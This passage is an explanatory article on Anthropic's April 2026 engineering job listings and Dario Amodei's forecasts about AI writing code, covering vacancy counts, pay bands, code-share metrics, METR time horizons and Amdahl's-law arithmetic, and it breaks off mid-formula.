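# Anthropic's engineering vacancies of April 2026 and Dario Amodei's predictions about AI and coding

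## What did Anthropic advertise in April 2026?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, co-founded it in 2021 with other former members of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In the second half of April 2026, news outlets reported that Anthropic had about 430 engineering jobs open, many with salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 a year. The number drew attention because Amodei had predicted in 2025 that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. In January 2026, he had also said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI models might be "six to 12 months away" from doing most or all of a software engineer's job (Fortune, 2026).

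These predictions are based on coding agents, AI systems that plan, write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. With an ordinary chatbot, a person has to insert and test the code it produces. Anthropic sells its own coding agent, Claude Code, which it first released as a preview in February 2025. By February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), software engineers had adopted it widely, and its creator, Boris Cherny, expected the title "software engineer" to start disappearing by the end of the year. Yet in April Anthropic appeared to be recruiting programmers by the hundred. In India Today, Ankita Garg wrote of a gap "between what is being said and what is being done".

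A junior engineer mostly carries out tasks that someone else has defined. A senior engineer also decides what to build and how the parts should fit together, reviews other people's code, and is responsible when the result fails. Anthropic, like many technology companies, has a grade above senior, which it calls "staff". The word "engineer" in a headline covers all of these people, although they spend very different shares of their time writing code. Anthropic's own economists, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), later found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior technical positions had become a smaller share of the company's hiring.

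### Where the number came from

Garg took the figure of 429 from Anthropic's careers site and presented it as the number of open engineering roles, such as research engineers, full-stack software engineers, performance engineers and engineering managers. The blogger JL (2026) reprinted her article in May in *Anthropic Says Software Engineers Will Be Obsolete*. TelecomLive's *Anthropic CEO said 'coding is going away', now it's hiring 434 engineers*, a news digest in circulation by 28 April, gave 434 engineers in its headline and approximately 454 open roles in its text.

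These figures look very much like totals for all vacancies at the company. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic's public vacancies page, *Join our team*, had about 436 job listings. About 155 were in sales and 42 in finance, and others were for lawyers, event managers and a campus security manager. Only about 140 had "engineer" or "engineering" in the title. Adding research scientists, technical program managers and solutions architects, who help customers use Claude, would still bring the count to less than half of the listings. On 10 April the page had about 420 listings. A company-wide total of 429 therefore fits a day between 10 and 23 April, and 434 fits a day close to 23 April.

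Anthropic is unlikely to have had 429 engineering jobs open in April. In an independent analysis, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, published in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the jobs that the company had open in early March. Sales and sales-related work made up 31 percent of them, up from 17 percent a year earlier, and research only 12 percent. If the sales share was similar in April, 429 engineering jobs would have meant more than 600 openings in total. The job board Jobera counted 394 in all departments on 22 May, and the *Anthropic* page of another board, refresh.cv, listed 379 in June.

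| Date (2026) | Count | What it covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | about 420 | all departments | Anthropic |
| second half of April | 429 | "engineering", as reported | JL, reprinting Garg |
| 23 April | about 436 | all departments | Anthropic |
| by 28 April | 434 and 454 | "engineers" in the headline, "roles" in the text | TelecomLive |
| 22 May | 394 | all departments | Jobera |
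| June | 379 | all departments | refresh.cv |

Someone most likely mistook the total number of vacancies on the careers site for the number of engineering vacancies. The figures match closely, but this is an inference, since neither Garg nor TelecomLive broke the number down. The 454 figure is harder to explain. It may come from a later day, or from counting a job once for each city, whereas Anthropic's page groups the city versions in a single row.

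The contrast that reporters drew still holds after the correction, but it is about a third of its reported size. About 140 open engineering titles is still a lot for a company with a little over 3,000 employees, according to Jobera. The titles covered most of the business, including training models, running them for customers, building the apps, security and data centers. Some were in the sales organization, such as forward deployed engineers, who go to a customer and build Claude into its systems. Anthropic was looking for them in London, Munich, Paris and several American cities.

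### What the jobs paid

The pay of $320,000 to $405,000 was real, but it was Anthropic's standard band for experienced engineers. Headlines presented it as the going rate for an engineer there, though it did not apply to all 430 jobs and was not new in April. *Software Engineer, Anthropic*, on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle, listed the same band in May 2025 and marked the job as senior and expert level. In January 2026 Anthropic was using the band for at least three staff-level positions. It wanted eight or more years of experience for *Staff Software Engineer, Claude Developer Platform (Backend)*, which concerns the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. It wanted seven to ten years or more for *Staff Software Engineer, Claude Developer Platform (Full Stack)* and at least six for *Staff Software Engineer, Platform*.

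Engineers on the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could earn more than many other engineers. In January 2026 Anthropic advertised a software engineering job on the team at $320,000 to $560,000, and a job board still listed the advertisement, *Software Engineer, Claude Code*, on 31 March. The job required at least five years of experience, less than the staff positions did.

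All these amounts are base salary. In the January listings, Anthropic added that the full package includes equity, benefits and in some cases incentive pay. TelecomLive wrongly described pay packages "as high as $405,000", a figure that was only the top of one base salary band. The other components can be much larger. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put the company's staff costs in November at more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year. That average across the whole workforce is about three times the top of the advertised band, so base salaries of the advertised size could not account for it alone. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*, reported in December that Anthropic's stock market flotation had made hundreds of early employees millionaires through their equity.

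The salary band is a poor guide to pay for the rest of the 430 jobs. In May, Jobera found a salary in only 67 percent of Anthropic's listings. The salaries listed for sales jobs are not directly comparable with those for engineers, because they include the commission a salesperson earns on reaching the target. Some jobs outside engineering also offered high pay. A May vacancy for a manager of incident response in the team that enforces Anthropic's usage rules offered $310,000 to $375,000.

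### What a count of listings can measure

Even a correct count of engineering listings would be a weak measure of how many engineers a company plans to hire. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single research engineer listing might lead to one hire, ten, or none. They add that nothing about current staff can be inferred from openings, because a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet.

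Some of Anthropic's listings covered more than one post, so counting each as a single post understates the total. The *Staff Software Engineer, Platform* listing covered five teams, including those responsible for billing, user accounts and the secure environments in which Claude runs code. Anthropic decided which team a successful candidate would join only after the interviews. The *Claude Developer Platform (Backend)* listing worked the same way, with "multiple roles open" under one title.

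In other cases the number of listings overstates the number of jobs. In April Anthropic was looking for account executives to sell to nonprofit and similar customers in French, Portuguese and Spanish. It advertised for each language in both London and Dublin, making six listings for what may have been three jobs. The page also included "expressions of interest", which invite applications for posts that may not exist, and several entries for the Anthropic Fellows Program, which takes on fellows rather than permanent staff.

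Anthropic set no deadline for the Claude Developer Platform jobs and reviewed applications as they came in, so an advertisement could stay up whether the company hired several people through it or nobody. Other listings closed quickly. On 22 May, Jobera recorded 95 new Anthropic listings and 146 closed ones for the month so far, with an average listing time of 18 days. These totals don't show whether a listing closed because someone got the job or because the company dropped the search. The fall in listings from about 436 in April to 379 in June therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic was hiring less. It may have filled posts faster than it advertised new ones, and the job boards may not count exactly as the company does.

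Job titles can also change while the total barely moves. On 10 April the careers page listed a "Software Engineer, Full-stack" and a "Software Engineer, Platform". By 23 April both titles had gone, and the same part of the page listed a "Senior Software Engineer, Full-stack" and a "Senior Software Engineer, Platform". The change doesn't affect a count of engineering jobs, but it matters a lot to a recent graduate looking for work.

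It is also unclear which jobs should count as engineering. Many of Anthropic's vacancies were for a "Research Engineer / Research Scientist", and the company tells applicants in *Shape how AI meets the world* that its engineers do lots of research and its researchers do lots of engineering. An "Applied AI Engineer" job was listed under sales. Two careful people could count the jobs on the same page and differ by dozens, but no reasonable definition gives a total of 429.

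### The GrepJob tracker

A better indicator would follow one type of job over time. The closest thing to it is a chart from GrepJob, a search site for software engineering jobs. GrepJob's maker, Kyle Moore, wrote on Product Hunt's *GrepJob* page that the site collects advertisements from companies' career pages every day and uses AI to extract the details of each one. The chart shows Anthropic's monthly number of open software engineering jobs alongside executives' statements about AI replacing programmers.

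The series starts in January 2025. In late February 2026, GrepJob's maker, posting as kylem866, reported in *Anthropic is hiring more SWEs than ever, despite AI replacement claims* that openings for software engineers (SWEs) had risen 170 percent since January 2025 and that the growth was accelerating. *Anthropic's SWE Hiring Up 188% While Its Leaders Say AI Will Replace*, from AI Productivity, used the same tracker and put the rise at 188 percent. By these figures, Anthropic had between 2.7 and 2.9 times as many software jobs open as at the start.

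The tracker is stronger evidence than the April headlines because it leaves out sales and accounting jobs and uses one method throughout. Its maker wanted to know whether Anthropic had begun to advertise fewer software jobs as its AI improved, and through February 2026 Anthropic had not. But the tracker still measures advertisements, with all the weaknesses described above, and both reports give the rise as a percentage without the starting number of jobs.

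Software openings seem to have grown at roughly the same pace as Anthropic's workforce, although the periods do not line up exactly. The company had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 and approximately 2,300 about two years later, according to a Fortune profile of Amodei. Welcome to the Jungle put its growth over a single year at 190 percent. A company that triples in size would be expected to have about three times as many vacancies of most kinds, so there is little sign that Anthropic's demand for software engineers grew faster than the company itself. Sales' share of open jobs, by contrast, nearly doubled in a year in Denain and Hutcheson's data.

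## What exactly did Amodei predict?

Between March 2025 and June 2026, Amodei made several forecasts about code and jobs, which press reports often merged into one claim that AI would soon replace programmers. Some are about how much code or engineering work AI models will do, and a company can hire engineers without contradicting them. Hiring can conflict only with his forecasts about how many people will have work, and most of these have no deadline.

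### March 2025: 90 percent of code

The 90 percent figure comes from a public conversation in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Its president, Mike Froman, asked Amodei where he stood between a future in which people can do far more than they can now and one in which they sit on the sofa and live on a universal basic income. Amodei expected a complicated mix of the two and used programming as his example. According to the transcript, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code in "three to six months", that is, between June and September 2025. He was less sure that AI would go on to write nearly all code, saying that in twelve months, by March 2026, it "may" be writing "essentially all of the code".

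Amodei did not say whose code he meant. It could have been code written at Anthropic, at the leading software companies or by everyone, and whether the forecast came true depends heavily on which of these it was.

He immediately added that the programmer would still have to specify what the program is for, make the overall design decisions, fit the new code to code that others have written, and judge whether a design is secure. He thought AI would make people more productive as long as they had some work of this kind left. He was relying on comparative advantage, the economic principle that people can usefully specialize in what they do relatively best, even when someone else is better at everything. But he did not expect this to last. "Eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems," he said. He thought this would happen in every industry, but he gave no date.

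A chief executive who believed all of this could sensibly keep hiring programmers as long as there were parts of the job that AI couldn't do. Amodei was also much gloomier about the long run than the 90 percent figure alone suggests.

### May 2025: half of entry-level office jobs

Two months later, on 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column on the American news site, reported Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030. These figures come from Axios' paraphrase. In his own words, Amodei described a possible future with a cure for cancer and an economy growing by 10 percent a year, "and 20% of people don't have jobs".

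The warning covered technology, finance, law and consulting, so junior programmers were only part of it. Axios also reported that Amodei and others feared employers would first stop opening new jobs, then stop replacing people who left, and only then use AI agents in place of their remaining staff. If that is right, vacancies for beginners should shrink before layoffs begin. Anthropic's vacancies in April 2026 would count against the forecast only if many of them were for beginners, but the salary band in the headlines was for experienced engineers.

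Amodei repeated the forecast in different words in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI "will disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. "Will" is firmer than the earlier "could", but "disrupt" is vaguer than "wipe out", since a disrupted job may survive in a changed form.

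### January 2026: the whole of software engineering

Amodei made the forecast that made the April vacancies look so odd on a panel in Davos with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) dates the panel to 20 January 2026. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, asked whether he still expected AI to match Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027. He thought that would not be far off, because models that are good at coding and AI research help build the next models, which speeds up development. He said some engineers at Anthropic had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote.

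He then made his forecast about software engineers, though headlines left out some of his hedging. In the World Economic Forum transcript, he says "I think, I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of their work "end to end".

This is a much larger claim than the one about 90 percent of code. End-to-end software engineering includes deciding what to build, then designing, coding, testing and running it. That covers most of what Amodei had set aside for people ten months earlier. The period runs from July 2026 to 20 January 2027, so some weeks remain as of early December 2026.

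Later in the panel, Amodei talked about hiring at Anthropic itself, which is more useful here than the forecast that made the news. He said he could foresee a time when, first at the junior end and then at the intermediate level, "we actually need less and not more people", and that the company was thinking about how to deal with that sensibly. He gave no date and did not extend the remark to senior engineers.

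Minton Beddoes also asked about the forecast for entry-level jobs, and Amodei stood by one to five years, counted from when he first made it. He saw that this fitted awkwardly with his belief that AI might be better than people at everything in one or two years. He explained that employers take time to replace people and that labor markets adapt. Most people once worked on farms, he said, and when machines took over that work they moved into factories and later into offices. He worried that this time the change would be too fast for people to adapt.

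Within a day, press coverage had dropped most of Amodei's hedges. Small (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*, wrote on 21 January that Amodei believed software engineers "may soon be an extinct species". The headline used the word "replace", but in the forecast Amodei had spoken of models doing the engineers' work and had not said that employers would dismiss them.

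A post circulating in September 2026 was almost certainly a repeat of Amodei's Davos remark. Its wording was identical to the headline of Small's January article, which gave the same six to 12 months. Readers could mistake the post for a new forecast and expect the change between March and September 2027, eight months later than Amodei had said.

### February 2026: from lines of code to demand for engineers

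Amodei gave his fullest account of what he had and had not predicted in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel asked what it meant to be "almost there" in software engineering, and whether the share of lines written by AI was a good measure. Amodei replied that people had repeatedly misunderstood his predictions. They had heard "90 percent of code" and thought he meant that companies would not need 90 percent of their engineers. He called those two claims "worlds apart" and placed them on a spectrum:

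1. Models write 90 percent of the lines of code.
2. Models write all of the code.
3. Models do 90 percent of software engineering tasks from end to end, including compiling programs, setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos.
4. Models do all of the tasks that software engineers have today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent.

None of these claims implies the next. If a model writes 90 percent of the lines, a person still has to understand the surrounding code well enough to write the rest, so going from 90 to 100 percent makes what Amodei called "a big difference in productivity".

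A model could write every line of code and still not do most of the engineering. Patel's example was the compiler, which turns the code people write into instructions a machine can run. In that sense, compilers already write all the lines of software, and software engineering has developed as a profession around them. Amodei agreed and called writing 90 percent of lines "a very weak criterion".

The step from 90 percent of tasks to all of them depends on which tasks are left. If the last tenth consists of decisions that the rest of the work must wait for, a company still needs people to make them, even if models do everything else. Amodei said that even when models can do every task engineers have today, engineers would not necessarily be out of work, because they could move to "new higher-level things" such as managing.

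An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two ends of the list are. Suppose engineers spend 40 percent of their time writing code, and a model does 90 percent of that writing without supervision. That frees 36 percent of their time, so the company could produce the same software with 64 engineers for every 100 it had before, a large cut but far less than 90 percent. If it wanted a little over one and a half times as much software, it would need all 100 again. The number of engineers would fall by 90 percent only if models also took over nearly all of the other work, and the company neither wanted much more software nor found new tasks for its engineers.

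Amodei's CFR answer of March 2025 already included the tasks he left to programmers, so he did not invent this distinction later to rescue a failed forecast. But he is partly responsible for the confusion. He told Patel that he thinks the 90 percent fall in demand "will happen", and he had been warning about entry-level jobs in the technology industry since May 2025. People who believe that Amodei expects far fewer software engineers are right, but they mistakenly attach that belief to his forecast about 90 percent of code and its 2025 deadline.

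He also misdated the 90 percent forecast, placing it "eight or nine months ago" when it was about eleven months old. Anyone counting from his recollection would give the forecast two or three extra months. In the same interview he expected models to manage end-to-end coding in "one or two years", or between February 2027 and February 2028, although in Davos he had suggested that most of software engineering might take only six to 12 months. The later deadline is for much the same achievement but runs more than a year beyond the earlier one. He told Patel that he was deliberately making weaker claims than he believed, which may account for the difference.

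### "Coding is going away first"

The phrase "coding is going away", which TelecomLive used in its April headline, comes from Amodei's interview with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath. The transcript from The Singju Post (2026) is dated 24 February 2026, and the conversation took place after Davos, since Kamath mentions having been in the room there. Kamath introduced the phrase when he asked whether coding was going away, or the engineering side of software, where a person acts as an architect. Amodei answered that "coding is going away first", then immediately rephrased this to say that AI models were doing the coding first. He said the broader task of software engineering would take longer, but models would eventually do that end to end as well. He gave no deadline for either.

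The headline left out the word "first", which removed the comparison Amodei was making. He also named work that might remain for people, including design, knowing what users want and managing teams of AI models. If AI does 95 percent of a task, he argued, the person doing the other 5 percent becomes 20 times as productive. Someone who does only a twentieth of each task can complete 20 tasks in the time one used to take. By the same arithmetic, a person left with 1 percent would be 100 times as productive, but Amodei thought things would get harder at that point. He did not explain why, though one plausible reason is that a company would have to find useful work for people who can each do 100 times as much.

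### May and June 2026: productivity and lasting job loss

On 5 May, about two weeks after the reports on Anthropic's vacancies, Amodei made nearly the same argument in New York, on stage with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. If AI automates 90 percent of a job, he said, everyone does the other 10 percent, which "expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. In *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) presented this as a change of narrative, but also noted Amodei's caveat that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might therefore cause "big disruption".

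Amodei did not predict how employers would respond to higher productivity. A company could do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the resources it has, which he said takes creativity. We therefore can't infer from his productivity forecast how many engineers a given company will employ.

In June, Amodei warned again in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite all efforts to prevent it, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He added in a footnote that the usual ways in which economies create new work might not keep up with the pace of AI. He denied being a "prophet of doom" and said that he gave such warnings so that governments and companies could prepare. He gave no number or date for the loss. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work*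 (2026), from the same month, likewise says that some displacement may be unavoidable, "though we cannot say how much".

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, described Amodei as moderating his position in May and escalating again in June. His emphasis certainly changed, and it may have changed with his audience, which went from bankers to policymakers. But he had already combined both positions in his CFR answer of March 2025, when he said people would become more productive until AI took over their remaining tasks. He has never settled how long the productive period will last. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, expects it to last at least a while. He wrote in July that he did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

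### Which forecasts can hiring test?

Most of Amodei's forecasts with deadlines are about what models can do, while those most directly relevant to the number of engineers have no deadline. It is therefore hard to show he was wrong by counting vacancies, and a company's hiring can't show he was right either.

| Claim | Date made | Date due | Does hiring engineers bear on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90 percent of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | No |
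| AI may write essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | No |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 | Slightly, and only the hiring of beginners |
| Models do most, maybe all, of software engineering end to end | January 2026 | July 2026 to January 2027 | Indirectly: engineers may move to new tasks |
| Anthropic needs fewer junior, then fewer mid-level people | January 2026 | None | Yes, if the figures separate job levels |
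| Demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent | February 2026 | None | Yes, but across all employers |
| AI may cause significant, lasting job loss | June 2026 | None | Very little |

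## Did AI come to write 90 percent of code?

AI was not writing 90 percent of the software industry's code by September 2025. It probably wrote only about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, though some teams there had reached 90 percent. The forecast came true on time only for those teams, or under a generous definition of code.

### The share at Anthropic

Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Amodei made his forecast the following month. If he meant Anthropic's merged code, he was predicting a rise from a few percent to 90 percent within six months.

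In September 2025, the deadline for the forecast, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. That autumn he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all code at Anthropic. Amodei said this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

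About seven months after the forecast, the AI safety organization Redwood Research checked these statements in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Drawing partly on private discussions with Anthropic employees, it estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of merged lines overall and 90 percent on a minority of teams. Counting all useful code, including scripts run only once, would bring the share closer to 90 percent. These are an outsider's estimates, and Redwood Research urged Anthropic to publish a precise figure and explain what it included.

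The company's figures for January 2026 also varied. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that Claude had produced all his code for more than two months and "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company. An Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70 to 90 percent, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026).

In June Anthropic reported that, by its measurements, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged in May 2026. This appears lower than Cherny's number, but the two probably count different things. Anthropic says in a footnote that its leaders' public estimates of 90 percent or more include scripts and experimental code, whereas the May figure covers only lines merged to production.

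The May figure is also conservative. Anthropic's system for tracing lines to Claude misses some, and other software generated some of the remaining lines. Suppose that of 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 82, other software generated 8 and people typed 10. Claude's share would be 82 percent of all the lines, but 89 percent of those written by either Claude or a person.

By August a social media post had misreported the May figure, claiming that 80 percent of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traced the error. The 80 percent was a share of code, and it doesn't show how many engineers work in any particular way.

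### One week's work, four different shares

Programmers save their work in steps called commits. They usually bundle several commits into a proposed change, or pull request, which joins the shared codebase once someone accepts it. The share of code written by AI can mean the share of lines, commits or accepted pull requests.

A hypothetical team merges ten changes in a week. A coding agent writes four long ones and rarely saves its work. People write the other six, all short, careful fixes, and save their work often. The agent also writes 3,000 lines of test scripts that the team throws away that week.

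| What the team counts | By the agent | Total | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 10 | 40 | 25 percent |
| Accepted changes | 4 | 10 | 40 percent |
| Merged lines | 1,600 | 2,000 | 80 percent |
| All lines, including discarded scripts | 4,600 | 5,000 | 92 percent |

All four figures are correct. A manager who wanted an impressive number could choose 92 percent and a skeptic could choose 25.

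A high AI share also doesn't mean that people write less code. If people type 400 lines a week and an agent adds 400, the agent's share is 50 percent. If the agent's output grows to 3,600 lines, its share reaches 90 percent while people still type 400. Redwood Research similarly notes that AI lets people easily generate a lot of low-value code, which raises the share much more than it raises useful output.

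AI companies have a further complication, because their models produce code as practice during training. Redwood Research left this out of its estimate.

### Other companies and public code

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reported that AI wrote about 20 to 40 percent of the code at most businesses other than Anthropic in January 2026. He judged Amodei's forecast largely true for Anthropic but wrong for code overall. He gave no method for the 20 to 40 percent figure, so it is best read as an informed journalist's summary of what companies were reporting.

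Google has since reported a much higher share. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, according to JBizNews' *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%*. That code is reviewed after AI drafts it, so the figure doesn't show who is responsible for it. Microsoft's widely quoted figure of about 30 percent is a poor guide to the company today, because its chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave it in April 2025, a month after Amodei's forecast.

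The 80 percent figure for OpenAI seems to be a description of programmers' experience in general, not a measurement of the company's codebase. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) attributes the figure to Greg Brockman, speaking at an investor's conference in the spring. But JBizNews quotes him as saying that coding tools had gone from writing "20% of your code to writing 80% of your code" during December.

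One team at OpenAI did reach 100 percent, but by design. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a five-month experiment in which the team built a product with no hand-written code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the code, and people only steered. The experiment shows that a working product can be built this way, but it didn't measure how much of OpenAI's other code AI writes.

The companies have an interest in reporting a high number, so independent counts are a useful check. Nolan cites a study in the journal Science, which estimated that AI wrote about 29 percent of Python functions from the United States on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The share was lower in other countries. The study covers only one programming language, and because journal articles take months to appear, it describes code from some time before January 2026.

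Another approach is to count the work that can be traced to coding agents. Amplifying's *OpenAI Codex*, a page in an index of coding agents, attributes 5.1 million pull requests on public GitHub to Codex as of 9 June 2026. The true number is probably higher, because the count misses work that nothing identifies as Codex's. The count can't be converted into a percentage without a matching total for human work.

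### Scoring the March 2025 forecast

Because Amodei never named the code he was talking about, both his defenders and his critics can find a count that suits them.

| Code counted | 90 percent by September 2025 | Essentially all by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some teams and individuals at Anthropic | Yes | Yes, Cherny for one |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Possibly | Possibly, if leaders' estimates are right |
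| Merged code at Anthropic | No, about 50 percent | No, a little over 80 percent in May |
| Code across the software industry | No | No, 20 to 40 percent at most companies in January |

The last row has the most natural reading. Amodei spoke of being "in a world where" AI writes essentially all of the code, which is an odd way to describe one company. On that reading, he was wrong by a wide margin.

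Amodei was right about the direction of change for Anthropic's merged code but expected it too soon. Redwood Research thought a reasonable version of the 90 percent forecast would take 9 to 15 months to come true, putting it between December 2025 and June 2026. The May figure falls near the end of that period and still doesn't establish that Claude wrote 90 percent of the code, although the true share may have been close. The forecast for March 2026 is harder to call a clear failure, since Amodei said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code by then.

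A rise from a few percent to more than 80 percent in about 15 months is still very fast. Amodei's March 2025 forecast was closer to the truth than a prediction of little change at Anthropic would have been.

### Can models do most of a software engineer's job?

Amodei forecast at Davos that models might do most or all of software engineers' work end to end. The forecast period ends on 20 January 2027. The share of code that AI writes can't show whether he was right. A better measure is the length of the tasks that models can finish, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tracked since 2025.

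METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large collection and has the models attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then fits a curve for each model, relating the chance of success to the length of the task. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is its time horizon. The newsletter Understanding AI describes one task that takes programmers about eight hours and involves writing custom code for graphics chips to handle trade executions without losing any of the program's functions.

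When Amodei spoke in Davos, the longest time horizon METR had measured on software tasks was about five hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by spring 2026, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks, and put the doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate the horizon would pass 40 hours, a normal working week, before the period covered by Amodei's Davos forecast ends. METR updated its results in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the progress was also getting harder to measure. The update added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable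 Tasks* (2026).

The trend is more certain than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation tried. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, because people differ in how long they take. A horizon estimated at 16 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 7 to 37. Even if 16 hours is exactly right, the model fails at half the tasks of that length, which no employer would accept from an engineer working unsupervised.

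METR's software tasks also leave out much of the job. They come with a set goal and a way to recognize success, both of which engineers often have to decide for themselves. METR has begun to test judgment as well, for example by asking models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the results useful, though the best recent models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

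Success rates on real work are lower than METR's horizons would suggest. OpenAI estimated how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help. In October 2026 the estimated rate was 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours it was 35 percent, up from 13. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

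*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares such data with METR-style estimates for the same models. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates are extrapolations from a broader index of AI capabilities, not METR's direct measurements, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. But those problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

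Anthropic's own results are better, though the two companies' success rates aren't comparable because Anthropic sorted tasks by how open-ended they were and OpenAI sorted them by length. In May, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. Anthropic still saw large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals, which is part of end-to-end engineering.

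With about six weeks left, models are very unlikely to do all of a software engineer's work by the deadline. Whether they do "most" of it depends, as with the 90 percent, on what one counts. Many of an engineer's tasks take minutes, and models may already be able to do most of those. Measured by hours of work, the claim looks premature, since at OpenAI more than half of the tasks worth two hours or more still failed or needed a person to step in.

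## How can a company automate most of its coding and still need more engineers?

When AI takes over most of the coding, each engineer can produce more software. A company then needs more engineers only if its demand for software grows faster than each engineer's output. That depends on how much of the job was coding, and on how much more software the company can use or sell once it costs less to make.

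### Coding is only part of the job

Suppose coding takes a share s of an engineer's time and AI makes it k times as fast, while the rest of the job takes as long as before. What used to be an hour of work now takes (1 − s) + s/k hours, so each engineer's output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes 40 percent of engineers' time and becomes ten times as fast, an hour's work takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 hours, and output rises to 1.56 times its original level. This is the same gain as in the earlier example, where 64 engineers could do the work of 100. Even if coding took no time, output would rise to only 1.67 times its original level, because the other 60 percent of the job would remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

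Amodei cites the law himself. In February 2026, when Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code, he told Patel that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. If coding became ten times as fast and the total speed-up was 20 percent, coding must have taken up less than a fifth of the time before. Amodei seems to have been talking about AI development as a whole, so engineers may have gained more on their own tasks.

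The formula overestimates the gain when AI creates new work. If checking the AI's code adds 0.1 hours to each hour of the original work, the total is 0.74 hours and the gain drops from 1.56 to 1.35. The formula underestimates the gain when AI also speeds up design, testing and review, because the 60 percent of the work that isn't coding then takes less time and the gain can exceed the ceiling of 1.67.

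### Cheaper software may sell in larger amounts

In the nineteenth century, the British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei appealed to this "Jevons paradox" in May 2026 when he argued that AI could make people more productive without putting them out of work.

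Whether it holds for engineers depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Call the increase in output per engineer A. If the price falls in proportion to 1/A, customers buy A^e times as much software. Dividing that by A gives the change in the number of engineers:

engineers needed = A^e / A = A^(e − 1)

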